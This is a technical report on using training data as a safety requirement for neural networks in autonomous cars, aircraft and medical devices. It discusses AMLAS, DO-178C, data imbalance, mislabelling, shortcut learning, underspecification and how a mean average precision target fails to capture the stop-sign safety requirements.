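# Training data as a safety requirement for neural networks

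## Background: trained networks, safety requirements and safety cases

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning model, such as a neural network, learns its behaviour. Programmers write the rules for most software, but a training procedure fits a neural network to examples instead, so the network's response to a new input depends heavily on what those examples contained. Engineers put such networks into cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone. The contents of a dataset therefore matter for safety, much as the wording of a specification does for ordinary software. Machine-learning developers usually judge a network by its average score on examples not used in training, whereas safety engineers want a reason to believe that a particular dangerous failure is rare enough.

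### Networks and the data that shapes them

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. For a camera system, the input is an image. One frame of HD video has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or a little over six million numbers, though developers usually shrink the image first. The output might be the corners of a box around each object in the frame, with a label such as "stop sign". The network computes this output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, which many papers call weights. The same code can detect stop signs, pedestrians or nothing at all, depending on its parameters.

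In supervised training, developers start from inputs that somebody has already labelled with the right answer. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, write the training set as n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is its label. They assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, and training aims to find a function h that approximates f. A loss function measures how wrong each answer is, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Developers have no written definition of f, which for stop signs is something like "the boxes a careful person would draw", so the training procedure can approximate it only from the n labelled images.

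A network could reproduce every label in its training set and still fail on new images, so developers hold some of the data back. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the usual three-way split. Developers use the training set to adjust the network's parameters. They use the validation set to compare versions of the network, then change the design or the training settings and try again. They leave the test set alone until they plan no more changes, because repeatedly choosing between versions by their score on the same images favours versions that happen to suit those images, and the score eventually overstates how well the network performs on new ones.

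Safety work adds a fourth dataset. Paterson and colleagues developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which divides the data as follows:

| Dataset | Who uses it | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Development team | Adjust the parameters |
| Validation data | Development team | Compare versions and settings |
| Internal test data | Development team | Decide whether a candidate model is fit for release |
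| Verification data | People independent of the development | Check the finished model against its safety requirements |

AMLAS groups training and validation data together as "development data". Verification data has a different character from the rest. The people who collect it look for trouble, for instance fog combined with a half-hidden sign in low light, and they include more such cases than a normal drive would contain. A score on verification data is therefore a poor estimate of how often the system fails on an ordinary day, which was never its purpose. (The vocabulary is a trap for newcomers. To a safety engineer, "validation" means checking that the requirements or the product are the right ones; to a machine-learning developer it means tuning.)

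### From a hazard to a number

A hazard is a condition or event in a system that can lead to harm. This report uses an example from Paterson and colleagues, in which an autonomous car has a camera, an object detector that finds and labels things in each frame, and a decision component that brakes when it determines that a stop sign is ahead. The object detector is the ML component, the part whose behaviour comes from a trained model. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed and hit something.

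A safety requirement is a statement of what a system or component must do, or must not do, to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. Getting from "don't miss stop signs" to a requirement that somebody can test takes several steps. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they could accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then need to know how many stop signs the car will meet in those 1,000 miles. With invented figures, one permitted miss and 500 signs give a permitted miss rate of 1 in 500 signs. But the detector sees each sign in many successive frames, and the decision component combines them, so the engineers work out how many frames with a correct detection the car needs per sign. Finally they ask how far away the sign must be for the car to stop comfortably, given its top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. Paterson and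 colleagues end up with three requirements:

- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A false detection can make a car brake for no reason and be hit from behind. Position matters because a sign beside a motorway exit may apply only to vehicles that are leaving, and a car that stops for it on the main carriageway endangers the traffic behind it. Paterson and colleagues list the factors behind these figures but do not show the calculation, so 95%, 1% and 1.2 metres are best taken as illustrations.

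The three requirements mean little without an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the stop-sign detector, the ODD includes four levels of rain, four levels of fog, the angle of glare, the ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, how badly the sign is damaged, and the road layouts the car will meet. A detector that satisfies SR1 in this domain may be useless outside it, and writing a complete ODD for public roads is an open research problem.

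A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British defence guidance adds that the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sensibly leaves those adjectives out of the definition, because a safety case that lacks these qualities is bad but is still a safety case. For the object detector, the main claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Narrower claims support the main claim, and evidence such as test results supports the narrower claims. The argument also has to state its assumptions, for example that somebody has identified the right safety requirements.

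### How conventional software supports such a claim

For ordinary software, engineers have an established way to supply the middle of the argument. The clearest example is DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US organisation RTCA that aviation authorities accept for approving airborne software. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) through Level D (minor) to Level E (none). Developers must meet more objectives when the possible effect is more severe.

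The developers start with the system requirements given to the software and refine them in stages. According to Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, high-level requirements set out what the software must do, and low-level requirements describe how to implement it, often in pseudo-code or formulas. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, an interview with a practitioner, Romanski says that high-level requirements describe behaviour at the software's boundary with the system, and that architectural decisions then break that behaviour down until the details of the implementation are fixed. Under DO-178C, refinement stops at low-level requirements, from which "Source Code can be directly implemented without further information."

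The braking software in the same car is an example. Suppose the high-level requirement is that the software shall demand braking once a confirmed stop sign is within stopping distance. A low-level requirement could then be to compute v²/(2a) from the speed v and assumed deceleration a, add 5 m, and set the brake demand to 1 if the distance to the sign is no greater than the result. A programmer can turn this into a few lines of code, and a reviewer can check them, without either making any judgement about driving. At 15 m/s and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the formula gives 37.5 m, so the reviewer can check that the code starts braking 42.5 m from the sign.

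Developers then link each piece of code back to its requirement. The link can be as simple as a comment above a function containing the requirement's identifier, as in Aravantinos and Diehl's example, and an engineer typically adds it by hand. These links help reveal gaps. A function that nobody can link to a requirement may be unnecessary, or may do something no one wanted. If a requirement has no code linked to it, somebody probably forgot to implement it.

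Holloway and Graydon, working at NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration, spelled out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found it to be an argument that the software is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements state. Correctness amounts to safety only if a separate process has got the system requirements right, as it is supposed to. If a requirement is bad, the standard helps developers implement it faithfully. Holloway and Graydon also found that for many objectives neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why meeting them is enough, and that people on the committee behind the standard largely agreed on the objectives but disagreed about the reasons for them. Despite these gaps, at each link in the chain a person can compare two documents and ask whether the second follows from the first.

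### Where the chain breaks

The first stages work well for the stop-sign detector, and SR1 to SR3 are good requirements. AMLAS then translates them into terms that suit a trained model. One of the resulting requirements is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score accounts for missed objects, false detections and how accurately the boxes are placed. Another is that the model must meet this minimum across the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.

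The next stage should be a low-level requirement, but the detector doesn't have one. It would have to state which boxes the detector must output for any grid of pixel values the camera might deliver, in a form a programmer could code from. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this gap is not an oversight. If engineers could break "find the stop signs" down that far, they could program the parts by hand and wouldn't need a network. They use networks where decades of trying to do this have produced worse results, as in computer vision. The gap therefore comes more from the task than from the technology. Banks and Ashmore similarly say that machine learning is arguably the wrong choice for a safety-related application when developers can specify the exact behaviour.

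Developers can still trace a trained network's code to requirements in the normal way, but this doesn't help much. The code performs the multiplications and additions, and it would be the same if the network were bad at its job. The parameters determine whether a detector is good or dangerous, and Aravantinos and Diehl point out that these are values in memory, not code. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, rate the parameters as at least as important as the code and add that they are not directly understandable. They form a very long list of numbers, and an engineer could not write a comment above any one of them naming the requirement it serves.

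*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the same gap and quotes a European aviation report, CoDANN II, in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". That description is right, but the paper goes too far in treating the network itself as non-deterministic. With its parameters fixed, an ordinary image network gives the same boxes for the same pixels every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks that both pass the tests. The requirement is also statistical, because it concerns a proportion of frames. A failed test in conventional software points to a defect that must be fixed, but a detector that fails on 5% of frames may still satisfy SR1.

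A proportion leaves open which cases fail. A detector might do well on ordinary roadside signs but miss every stop sign that a road worker holds up by hand. If such signs are rare or absent in the test images, the detector can still score above 0.90 in every listed kind of weather. A reviewer would find a similar omission in the braking formula by reading it, but the detector has no such formula to read.

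How much this matters depends on how much harm the software can do. DO-178C sets objectives for low-level requirements only from Level C upwards, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that the traceability problem does not prevent compliance at Level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) use this in *Runway Sign Classifier*, a research demonstration of a camera system that reads airport signs. To reach Level C, they run two different networks side by side, each developed only to Level D, and a conventional monitor suppresses the output when the two disagree. This is a clever way to work around the gap, but it doesn't close it, and it transfers badly to cars. If both networks missed the same stop sign, the monitor would not detect the error. A missed stop sign can kill people, whereas Level D covers only failures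 with minor effects.

Banks and Ashmore propose that the training data should stand in for the missing requirements. Whether or not one accepts this, the safety case needs some basis for claiming that the detector will work on images no one has tested. An engineer can use a formula to explain why the braking software will act correctly at an untried speed. The engineer has only a dataset, a training procedure and results on other images to support the claim that the detector will find a stop sign half hidden by a branch, at dusk, in a street no one has photographed. What would have to be true of that dataset, and how could anyone check it, before those results justified the claim that the detector meets SR1 throughout its ODD?

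## How training data fixes behaviour, and what it leaves undetermined

Like Banks and Ashmore, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) treats training data as a substitute for the missing low-level requirements, describing "data encoding the requirements which will be embodied in the resulting ML model". Unlike a written requirement, which applies to every case it names, a training example affects the network only through its share of an average. Many of the problems a dataset can have follow from this averaging.

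### The training objective

Write θ for the network's parameters and h(x; θ) for its output on input x. Training looks for values of θ that make the average loss over the n examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ ℓ(h(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Here ℓ is the loss function. Training usually starts from random parameters. It takes a small batch of examples, computes which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. The hazard analysis and the ODD are not in the formula, so they influence the network only if somebody has built them into the examples, the labels or ℓ.

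Suppose a developer has 10,000 images, each containing one stop sign, and 9,900 of them come from daytime and 100 from night. The average then splits into two parts:

L(θ) = 0.99 × (average day loss) + 0.01 × (average night loss)

A model that finds every sign by day and none at night is right on 9,900 of 10,000 images, or 99%. A second model that misses 2% of the day signs but finds every night sign is right on 9,702 + 100 = 9,802 images, or 98.02%. A developer who compares the two by accuracy will pick the first, which can't find a stop sign at night. Holding back a random tenth of the images as a test set doesn't help, since it will contain about 990 day images and 10 night images, and the first model will again score about 99%.

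The same weights, 0.01 for night and 0.99 for day, apply during training. If a change to the parameters would cut the average night loss by 0.5 and raise the average day loss by 0.01, L would change by −0.005 + 0.0099 = +0.0049. Because L would rise, training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

This trade-off matters most for small networks. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) cites the known result that deep networks easily fit even randomly assigned labels. A network with that much capacity can fit 100 night images alongside 9,900 day images. It may still miss the sign in the next night image, particularly if all 100 came from two drives through the same suburb. Developers often correct for imbalance by giving rare examples more weight. If each night image counts 99 times, night and day images have equal total weight in L,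 but the network still has only 100 night scenes to learn from.

This dataset contains no fog, so fog has a weight of zero. The detector will still output boxes in fog, because its multiplications and additions work on any pixel values, but no term in L rises when those boxes are wrong. Its behaviour in fog is a by-product of training on other conditions. The detector may still work well in fog, but L does not measure whether it does.

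### Adding and removing a slice of the data

The direct way to find out what a group of examples contributes is to train a model without it and compare that model with one trained on all the data. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines a group's influence by this comparison.

In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the day-and-night example at full scale, because they needed specialised detectors to combine. They randomly picked 27,971 day images and 27,971 night images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and set aside a tenth of each for validation. They trained detectors of the same design on the day images, the night images or both, and tested them on a separate set of 3,929 day images and 3,929 night images. The table gives their results for a small and a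 large detector, both trained from scratch. The scores are mAP50, the mean average precision when a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

| Detector | Training images | Day | Dawn or dusk | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv7-tiny (6.2 million parameters) | Day only | 46.53 | 45.00 | 34.92 |
| YOLOv7-tiny | Night only | 32.62 | 34.62 | 43.20 |
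| YOLOv7-tiny | Both | 46.39 | 45.87 | 45.80 |
| YOLOv7x (71.3 million parameters) | Day only | 59.49 | 57.73 | 49.28 |
| YOLOv7x | Night only | 48.34 | 49.95 | 53.34 |
| YOLOv7x | Both | 59.79 | 59.18 | 56.06 |

Leaving out the night images lowered the small detector's score by 10.9 points at night and made almost no difference by day. Pavlitska and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated training runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the score at night fell in all eight combinations of detector and starting point they tested, by 4.7 to 10.9 points.

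Quantity could account for part of the loss, since the detectors trained on both sets had twice as many images. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), another study of image generators, controls for this by comparing retraining without a chosen group of examples to retraining without the same number of randomly chosen ones. Any difference between the two then comes from which examples were removed. In the driving experiment, the day-only and night-only detectors allow a similar check because they were trained on the same number of images. At night they differ by 8.3 points for the small detector and 4.1 for the large one.

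The number of training images per condition is evidence of how a detector will behave, but two other results in the table show that it isn't enough to predict the behaviour. No detector had any training images marked as dawn or dusk, yet the small day-only detector scored 45.00 in those conditions, nearly as high as its daytime score. The small detector trained on both day and night images also did better at night than the one trained on night images alone. A detector uses the same parameters in all conditions, so a missing condition may be harmless if it resembles one that is present, and day images can teach a network something useful about cars at night.

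In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) instead added night images to the training of day-trained pedestrian detectors. They measured the log-average miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians a detector misses, averaged over nine settings that allow different numbers of false alarms per image. The Pedestron detector scored 14% by day and 20% at night. After further training on 4,000 real night images, its night score fell to 14%. A YOLO detector's night score fell from 19% to 16%. They tested the adapted detectors only at night, so the figures don't show whether the detectors got worse by day.

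### Wrong labels

Training fits a wrong label as if it were right, because the objective contains the labels but no independent record of the truth. The damage depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose that 10% of a group of similar stop-sign images are mislabelled "no sign" at random. With log loss, a common choice for yes-or-no decisions, an output of 0.9 gives the lowest average loss on these images. A detector that reports a sign whenever its output exceeds 0.5 will still report these signs.

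If the labellers never drew boxes around signs held up by road workers, a detector achieves the lowest loss by ignoring those signs. If the same people labelled the test images, ignoring a hand-held sign also counts as correct there and finding one counts as a false detection, so no score computed from those labels will reveal the problem.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a language model's answers back to its training examples, shows that training examples can cause a model's false answers. Its training texts contain planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy", which models then repeat. The researchers removed the ten examples per entity that each tracing method ranked as most influential, then retrained the models. False answers decreased more when good tracing methods chose the examples than when simpler baselines did.

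George and colleagues also tried artificial night images. They used image generators to turn labelled day photographs into night scenes and kept the original boxes. Adding images from one generator, InstructPix2Pix, raised Pedestron's miss rate at night from 20%, with no night data, to 37%. They attributed the rise to artefacts and altered content, which left boxes that no longer matched the pedestrians. That is plausible, but the generator had also shrunk the images from 1920 × 1024 to 576 × 320 pixels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Adding real night images equal to 10% of the artificial set, a little over 400 pictures, brought the miss rate back down to 20%.

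### Shortcut learning

A network can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the label in the data. If nearly every stop sign in the training set stands next to a white line painted across the road, a detector can reduce its loss by responding to the line. It may then miss a stop sign held by a road worker in the middle of a street, where there is no line, and report signs at junctions that have only a line. The detector still passes a test set drawn from the same images, because those images contain the same lines.

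Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented this in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept those from the third, in Indiana, for external testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They scored the network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

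The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals together and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score was higher than either because telling the hospitals apart also helps when their images are mixed. An image from Mount Sinai was 28 times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH, and ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both.

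The drop in Indiana would be weak evidence on its own, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the three sites labelled their images differently. People labelled the Indiana images, while two different text-processing programs labelled the others. A second experiment is much more convincing. Zech and colleagues assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on internal test data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the network scored higher on internal test data but no higher in Indiana.

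Researchers are still finding shortcuts in newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines a typical one in the detection of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so the tube is often visible in images with a positive label. A network that has learned to spot the tube works best on patients who are already being treated, when detection is least useful. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real X-rays to see how a model's output changes, and its results indicate that state-of-the-art diagnostic models may also use shortcuts. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara et al. (2025) showed that networks can tell a patient's sex and race from a brain scan. They then trained Alzheimer's classifiers on deliberately biased data, and the classifiers' accuracy for different groups shifted compared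 with a baseline, as expected if they were using those attributes. People reviewing the images might never think to look for such cues.

### Underspecification

In the pneumonia study, the shortcut improved predictions on the pooled data, so a network had to use it to get the best score. Often, though, two features predict equally well on the training data, which then doesn't determine which one a network uses.

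A toy stop-sign detector shows how training data can leave behaviour undetermined. It computes a score w₁ × octagon + w₂ × red, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and reports a stop sign if the score is above 0.5. In its training images, every stop sign is both octagonal and red, and nothing else is either. With squared error as the loss, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly. Because the two features always occur together, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If w₁ starts 0.8 above w₂, training ends at w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1. If it starts 0.8 below, the result is 0.1 and 0.9. Both detectors classify every training image correctly, as well as every test image from the same source. But on an old stop sign whose red has faded to white, the detector that relies on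 shape gives a score of 0.9 and reports the sign, while the one that relies on colour gives 0.1 and misses it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its standard treatment. They start from the predictive risk of a model f, which is its expected loss on new examples from the training distribution P:

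R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from P

A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models whose R(f) is about equally low. All of them will pass a test on data from P, but they may behave very differently on data from another distribution, and nothing in the pipeline selects the ones that behave well there.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on corrupted ones. The spread varied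 a lot between corruptions, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Even on the ordinary images, two copies with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers for 16% of the pictures on average. Two detectors could therefore both comply with SR1 and fail on different signs.

The same paper has an example closer to a real safety decision. Ten networks for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting point of their last training stage. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new type. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the small sample was unlikely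 to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

In the toy case, adding one correctly labelled image of a faded sign to the training data solves the problem, because w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 is then the only perfect fit. Real networks have millions of parameters, and nobody has a list of all the features that always appear together in a dataset, so developers can add such examples only for the coincidences they have thought of.

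More recent work looks at where the variation comes from and whether more data removes it. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, the six error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On recordings from another collection, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the first set did worst. All six runs started from the same parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, 78% of the variation in their main measure, a gap in error rates between ethnic groups, remained. This suggests that the remaining variation came from the order of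 the examples, although they did not control for small differences in how the processors did arithmetic.

More training data did not always reduce the variation. Going from 460 to 960 hours of speech, with more varied recordings, reduced it without eliminating it, but going from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean speech increased it by a factor of 1.37. This suggests that variety matters more than volume, but the experiment designed to separate the two was inconclusive. The study also covers only speech and fairness, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a stop-sign detector.

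*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which equally good models can differ. They can give different answers for particular inputs, or they can give the same answer based on different features. The toy detectors differ only in the second way until they are shown the faded sign, so comparing their answers on ordinary images would not have revealed the difference.

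Seed variation also makes it harder to tell whether a change to the data helped. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to show that this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another. If a developer adds 500 foggy images, retrains once and sees a better score in fog, the improvement may be due to the seed rather than the new images. Retraining also complicates a safety case, because earlier tests were run on a network with the old parameters. Even if the new network is trained on the same data and has the same average score, it may behave differently in fog.

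### What architecture, augmentation and training settings contribute

The choice of network can matter as much as the data. In the experiment by Pavlitska and colleagues, the large detector scored 49.28 at night without any night images in its training set, while the small detector scored 45.80 with about 25,000 of them. Night images improved the large detector by 6.8 points, a benefit that comparing those two scores alone would hide. The starting parameters matter too. One medium-sized detector trained only on day images gained 4.0 points at night when it started from a model pretrained on a general image collection.

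Augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples, such as mirrored or darkened photographs, with labels that the developer assumes still hold. This assumption needs checking for each task, because mirroring a photograph doesn't change whether it shows a pedestrian but does turn a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. When the assumption holds, augmentation can replace much of the data collection. George and colleagues built a generator that penalises changes to the pedestrians, and used it to turn 4,266 day images into night scenes. With these images alone, Pedestron's miss rate at night fell from 20% to 16%. It fell to 14% when they added a fifth as many real night images, which matched the result from 4,000 real ones. YOLO's miss rate fell less, from 19% to 18% with artificial images and to 17% with a few real ones added. Even InstructPix2Pix, which performed very badly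 in George and colleagues' tests, can help. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports that mAP50 at night rose from 0.336 to 0.457 in one experiment on simulated data, after the generated images were filtered.

Kuwajima and colleagues call training data a large, indirect part of the design specification, which also includes the training settings (the model's structure, initial parameters, learning rate and random seeds). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise treats training data and learning parameters together as the source of most low-level requirements. Both views fit the experiments better than the idea that the data alone determines what the network will do. Recording the settings helps developers reproduce a network, whether or not it behaves well. For the stop-sign detector, they can ask for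 data on which particular failures increase the training loss, such as boxed hand-held signs, signs without a line on the road and signs that have lost their colour. They still have to test the particular network that training produces.

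## Deriving data requirements from a safety requirement

Someone requesting images of hand-held signs or faded paint has a particular failure in mind. A reviewer also needs to know which failures nobody thought of, so the requests have to follow from the safety requirement in steps that another person can check. Banks and Ashmore look for such steps in DO-178C and apply its checks on written requirements to data, while AMLAS works down from the hazard.

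### Training data in place of low-level requirements

Banks and Ashmore call training data "an abstract form" of low-level requirements and propose that engineers review it as such. Under DO-178C, reviewers check that low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirements, conform to standards and are compatible with the onboard computer. They also check that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent, verifiable, traceable and algorithmically correct.

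Some of these seven checks make little sense for a collection of sensor recordings, so Banks and Ashmore turn them into nine areas in which a safety case needs confidence in the data. Their example is a fictional drone that must detect when it has landed on a rough strip, where the usual undercarriage switch is no use. A network receives vertical and horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed, and outputs "in air", "on approach", "landing" or "landed". The developers record landings with a light aircraft and use a generative model to produce many more.

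| Area of confidence | DO-178C check behind it | In the drone example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D1: relates to the intent of the high-level requirements | Traceability, algorithmic correctness | Simple for recorded landings; for synthetic ones it takes detailed knowledge of the drone and the generator |
| D2: no bias | Algorithmic correctness | Recordings from a narrow range of conditions, which the generator then amplifies |
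| D3: sufficient | Compliance | Conditions with few landings, which may mean restricting flights until more data exists |
| D4: correct in form and meaning | Accuracy and consistency, algorithmic correctness | Values within range, realistic distributions, no tampering |
| D5: normal and abnormal situations | Compliance | The altimeter reads 100 feet while every other input indicates a landing |
| D6: self-consistent | Accuracy and consistency | A smooth landing in the wet that looks like flight |
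| D7: conforms to standards | Conformity to standards | As for ordinary software |
| D8: suits the target computer | Compatibility | As for ordinary software |
| D9: verifiable | Verifiability | As for ordinary software, though direct checks may be impossible |

In row D6, stray reflections from wet ground can make the laser altimeter read high, and a gentle touchdown hardly registers on the accelerometers. The recording is labelled "landing", but its four numbers look like those of a drone in the air. No training procedure can separate two examples that have the same inputs and different labels. If a reviewer finds such a pair, the drone may need another sensor, which is a fault in the system design rather than the data.

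Banks and Ashmore note that every DO-178C check has at least one counterpart among the nine areas, and they take this to suggest that the areas are necessary. The mapping shows only that the list leaves out none of the seven checks. It doesn't show that every area is needed, because without D2, the area for bias, algorithmic correctness would still have D1 and D4 as counterparts, and the other six checks would keep theirs. Banks and Ashmore are careful not to call the nine areas sufficient.

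### How far the analogy holds

One objection is that examples specify behaviour poorly. The braking formula covers every speed, whereas 10,000 recorded landings don't determine what the drone should do on the next one. Banks and Ashmore accept that the requirements are only implicit in the data, and propose explicit checks to compensate. A reviewer can't work out the drone's behaviour from the data, but can check whether the dataset contains landings with a failed altimeter. This answer works better without the claim that the data *is* the requirement. A written data requirement, such as "the data shall include landings in which any one input has failed", fills the gap in the chain because it can be compared with both the high-level requirement above it and the dataset below it.

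A more serious problem is that a dataset may meet every data requirement and still produce a bad model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same data, and the classifiers behaved differently on pixelated pictures. Banks and Ashmore limit their claim to the requirements and exclude the implementation. Conventional software has the same division, since perfect low-level requirements don't guarantee correct code, but its failures are easier to diagnose. When code fails, an engineer can usually find out whether the programmer departed from the requirement or the requirement was wrong. When a detector misses a sign in fog, the cause may be too few foggy images, bad labels, an unlucky seed or too small a network, and often nobody can tell which without retraining. So data requirements can support a safety case only alongside tests of the trained model.

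Even data requirements detailed enough to replace low-level requirements need not tell an engineer how to write the program. They specify which cases need a right answer and leave the answer to the person who labels them. "Include signs half hidden by branches" is easy to write and to check, but it doesn't explain how to find such a sign in a grid of pixels. This answers another possible objection to Banks and Ashmore's proposal. Following Salay and Czarnecki, they doubt that machine learning should be used for tasks that can be specified exactly, and one could argue that detailed data requirements make the task such a case. The objection is stronger for the drone, whose network maps four numbers to four states, because an engineer might manage much of that with thresholds. Where part of the behaviour has an exact rule, a conventional monitor can enforce it, though Banks and Ashmore warn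 that such containment could cancel the benefit of using machine learning.

### From SR1 to a mean average precision of 0.90

AMLAS has a step between the safety requirement and the data. Paterson and colleagues combine SR1 (95% of frames within 80 metres), SR2 (under 1% false detections) and SR3 (within 1.2 metres) into MLR1, a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90. MLR2 applies the same minimum across the listed conditions.

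Computing average precision starts with running the detector on labelled images and collecting its predicted boxes, each with a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), the measure mAP50 uses. The boxes are then ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true signs found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all object classes. MLR1 concerns only one class, so mAP equals average precision.

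Suppose the test images contain ten stop signs. The detector's eight most confident boxes are correct, the ninth is false, the tenth is correct, and the detector never finds the last sign. Each sign found adds 0.1 times the precision at that point, so the score is 8 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.89, just too low for MLR1. A detector that finds nine of the ten signs with no false detections scores exactly 0.90 and passes. But it misses one sign in ten, counted frame by frame, and SR1 allows only one in twenty, so a detector can satisfy MLR1 and still violate the requirement that MLR1 is supposed to represent.

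Meeting MLR1 doesn't guarantee SR2 either. Suppose a detector finds the sign in each of 1,000 frames but also draws 50 false boxes, each in a different frame and with lower confidence than any true box. Its average precision is a perfect 1. But if the confidence threshold is low enough to let the false boxes through, the detector reports phantom signs in 5% of frames, five times the limit. A higher threshold would exclude the false boxes, but MLR1 doesn't specify one.

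SR3 is in metres, while IoU compares areas in an image. MLR1 sets no IoU threshold, but 0.5 is a common choice. At that threshold, a box of the right size can be off sideways by up to a third of the sign's width. For a sign 75 cm wide, that is 25 cm, which is far stricter than SR3. But a centred box 1.41 times as wide and as tall as the sign also just meets the threshold. If the car judged distance from the size of that box, it would place a sign 60 metres away at about 42 metres.

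Paterson and colleagues don't calculate 0.90 but propose to justify it by estimating distances from the development images and showing that an IoU bad enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates SR3. The safety case needs the converse, that any box that violates SR3 also fails the mAP requirement, and the oversized box is a counterexample. AMLAS advises that a single value can rarely capture safe performance. For the stop sign, developers could instead test the false-detection rate, the detection rate within 80 metres and the position error at the confidence threshold the car will use.

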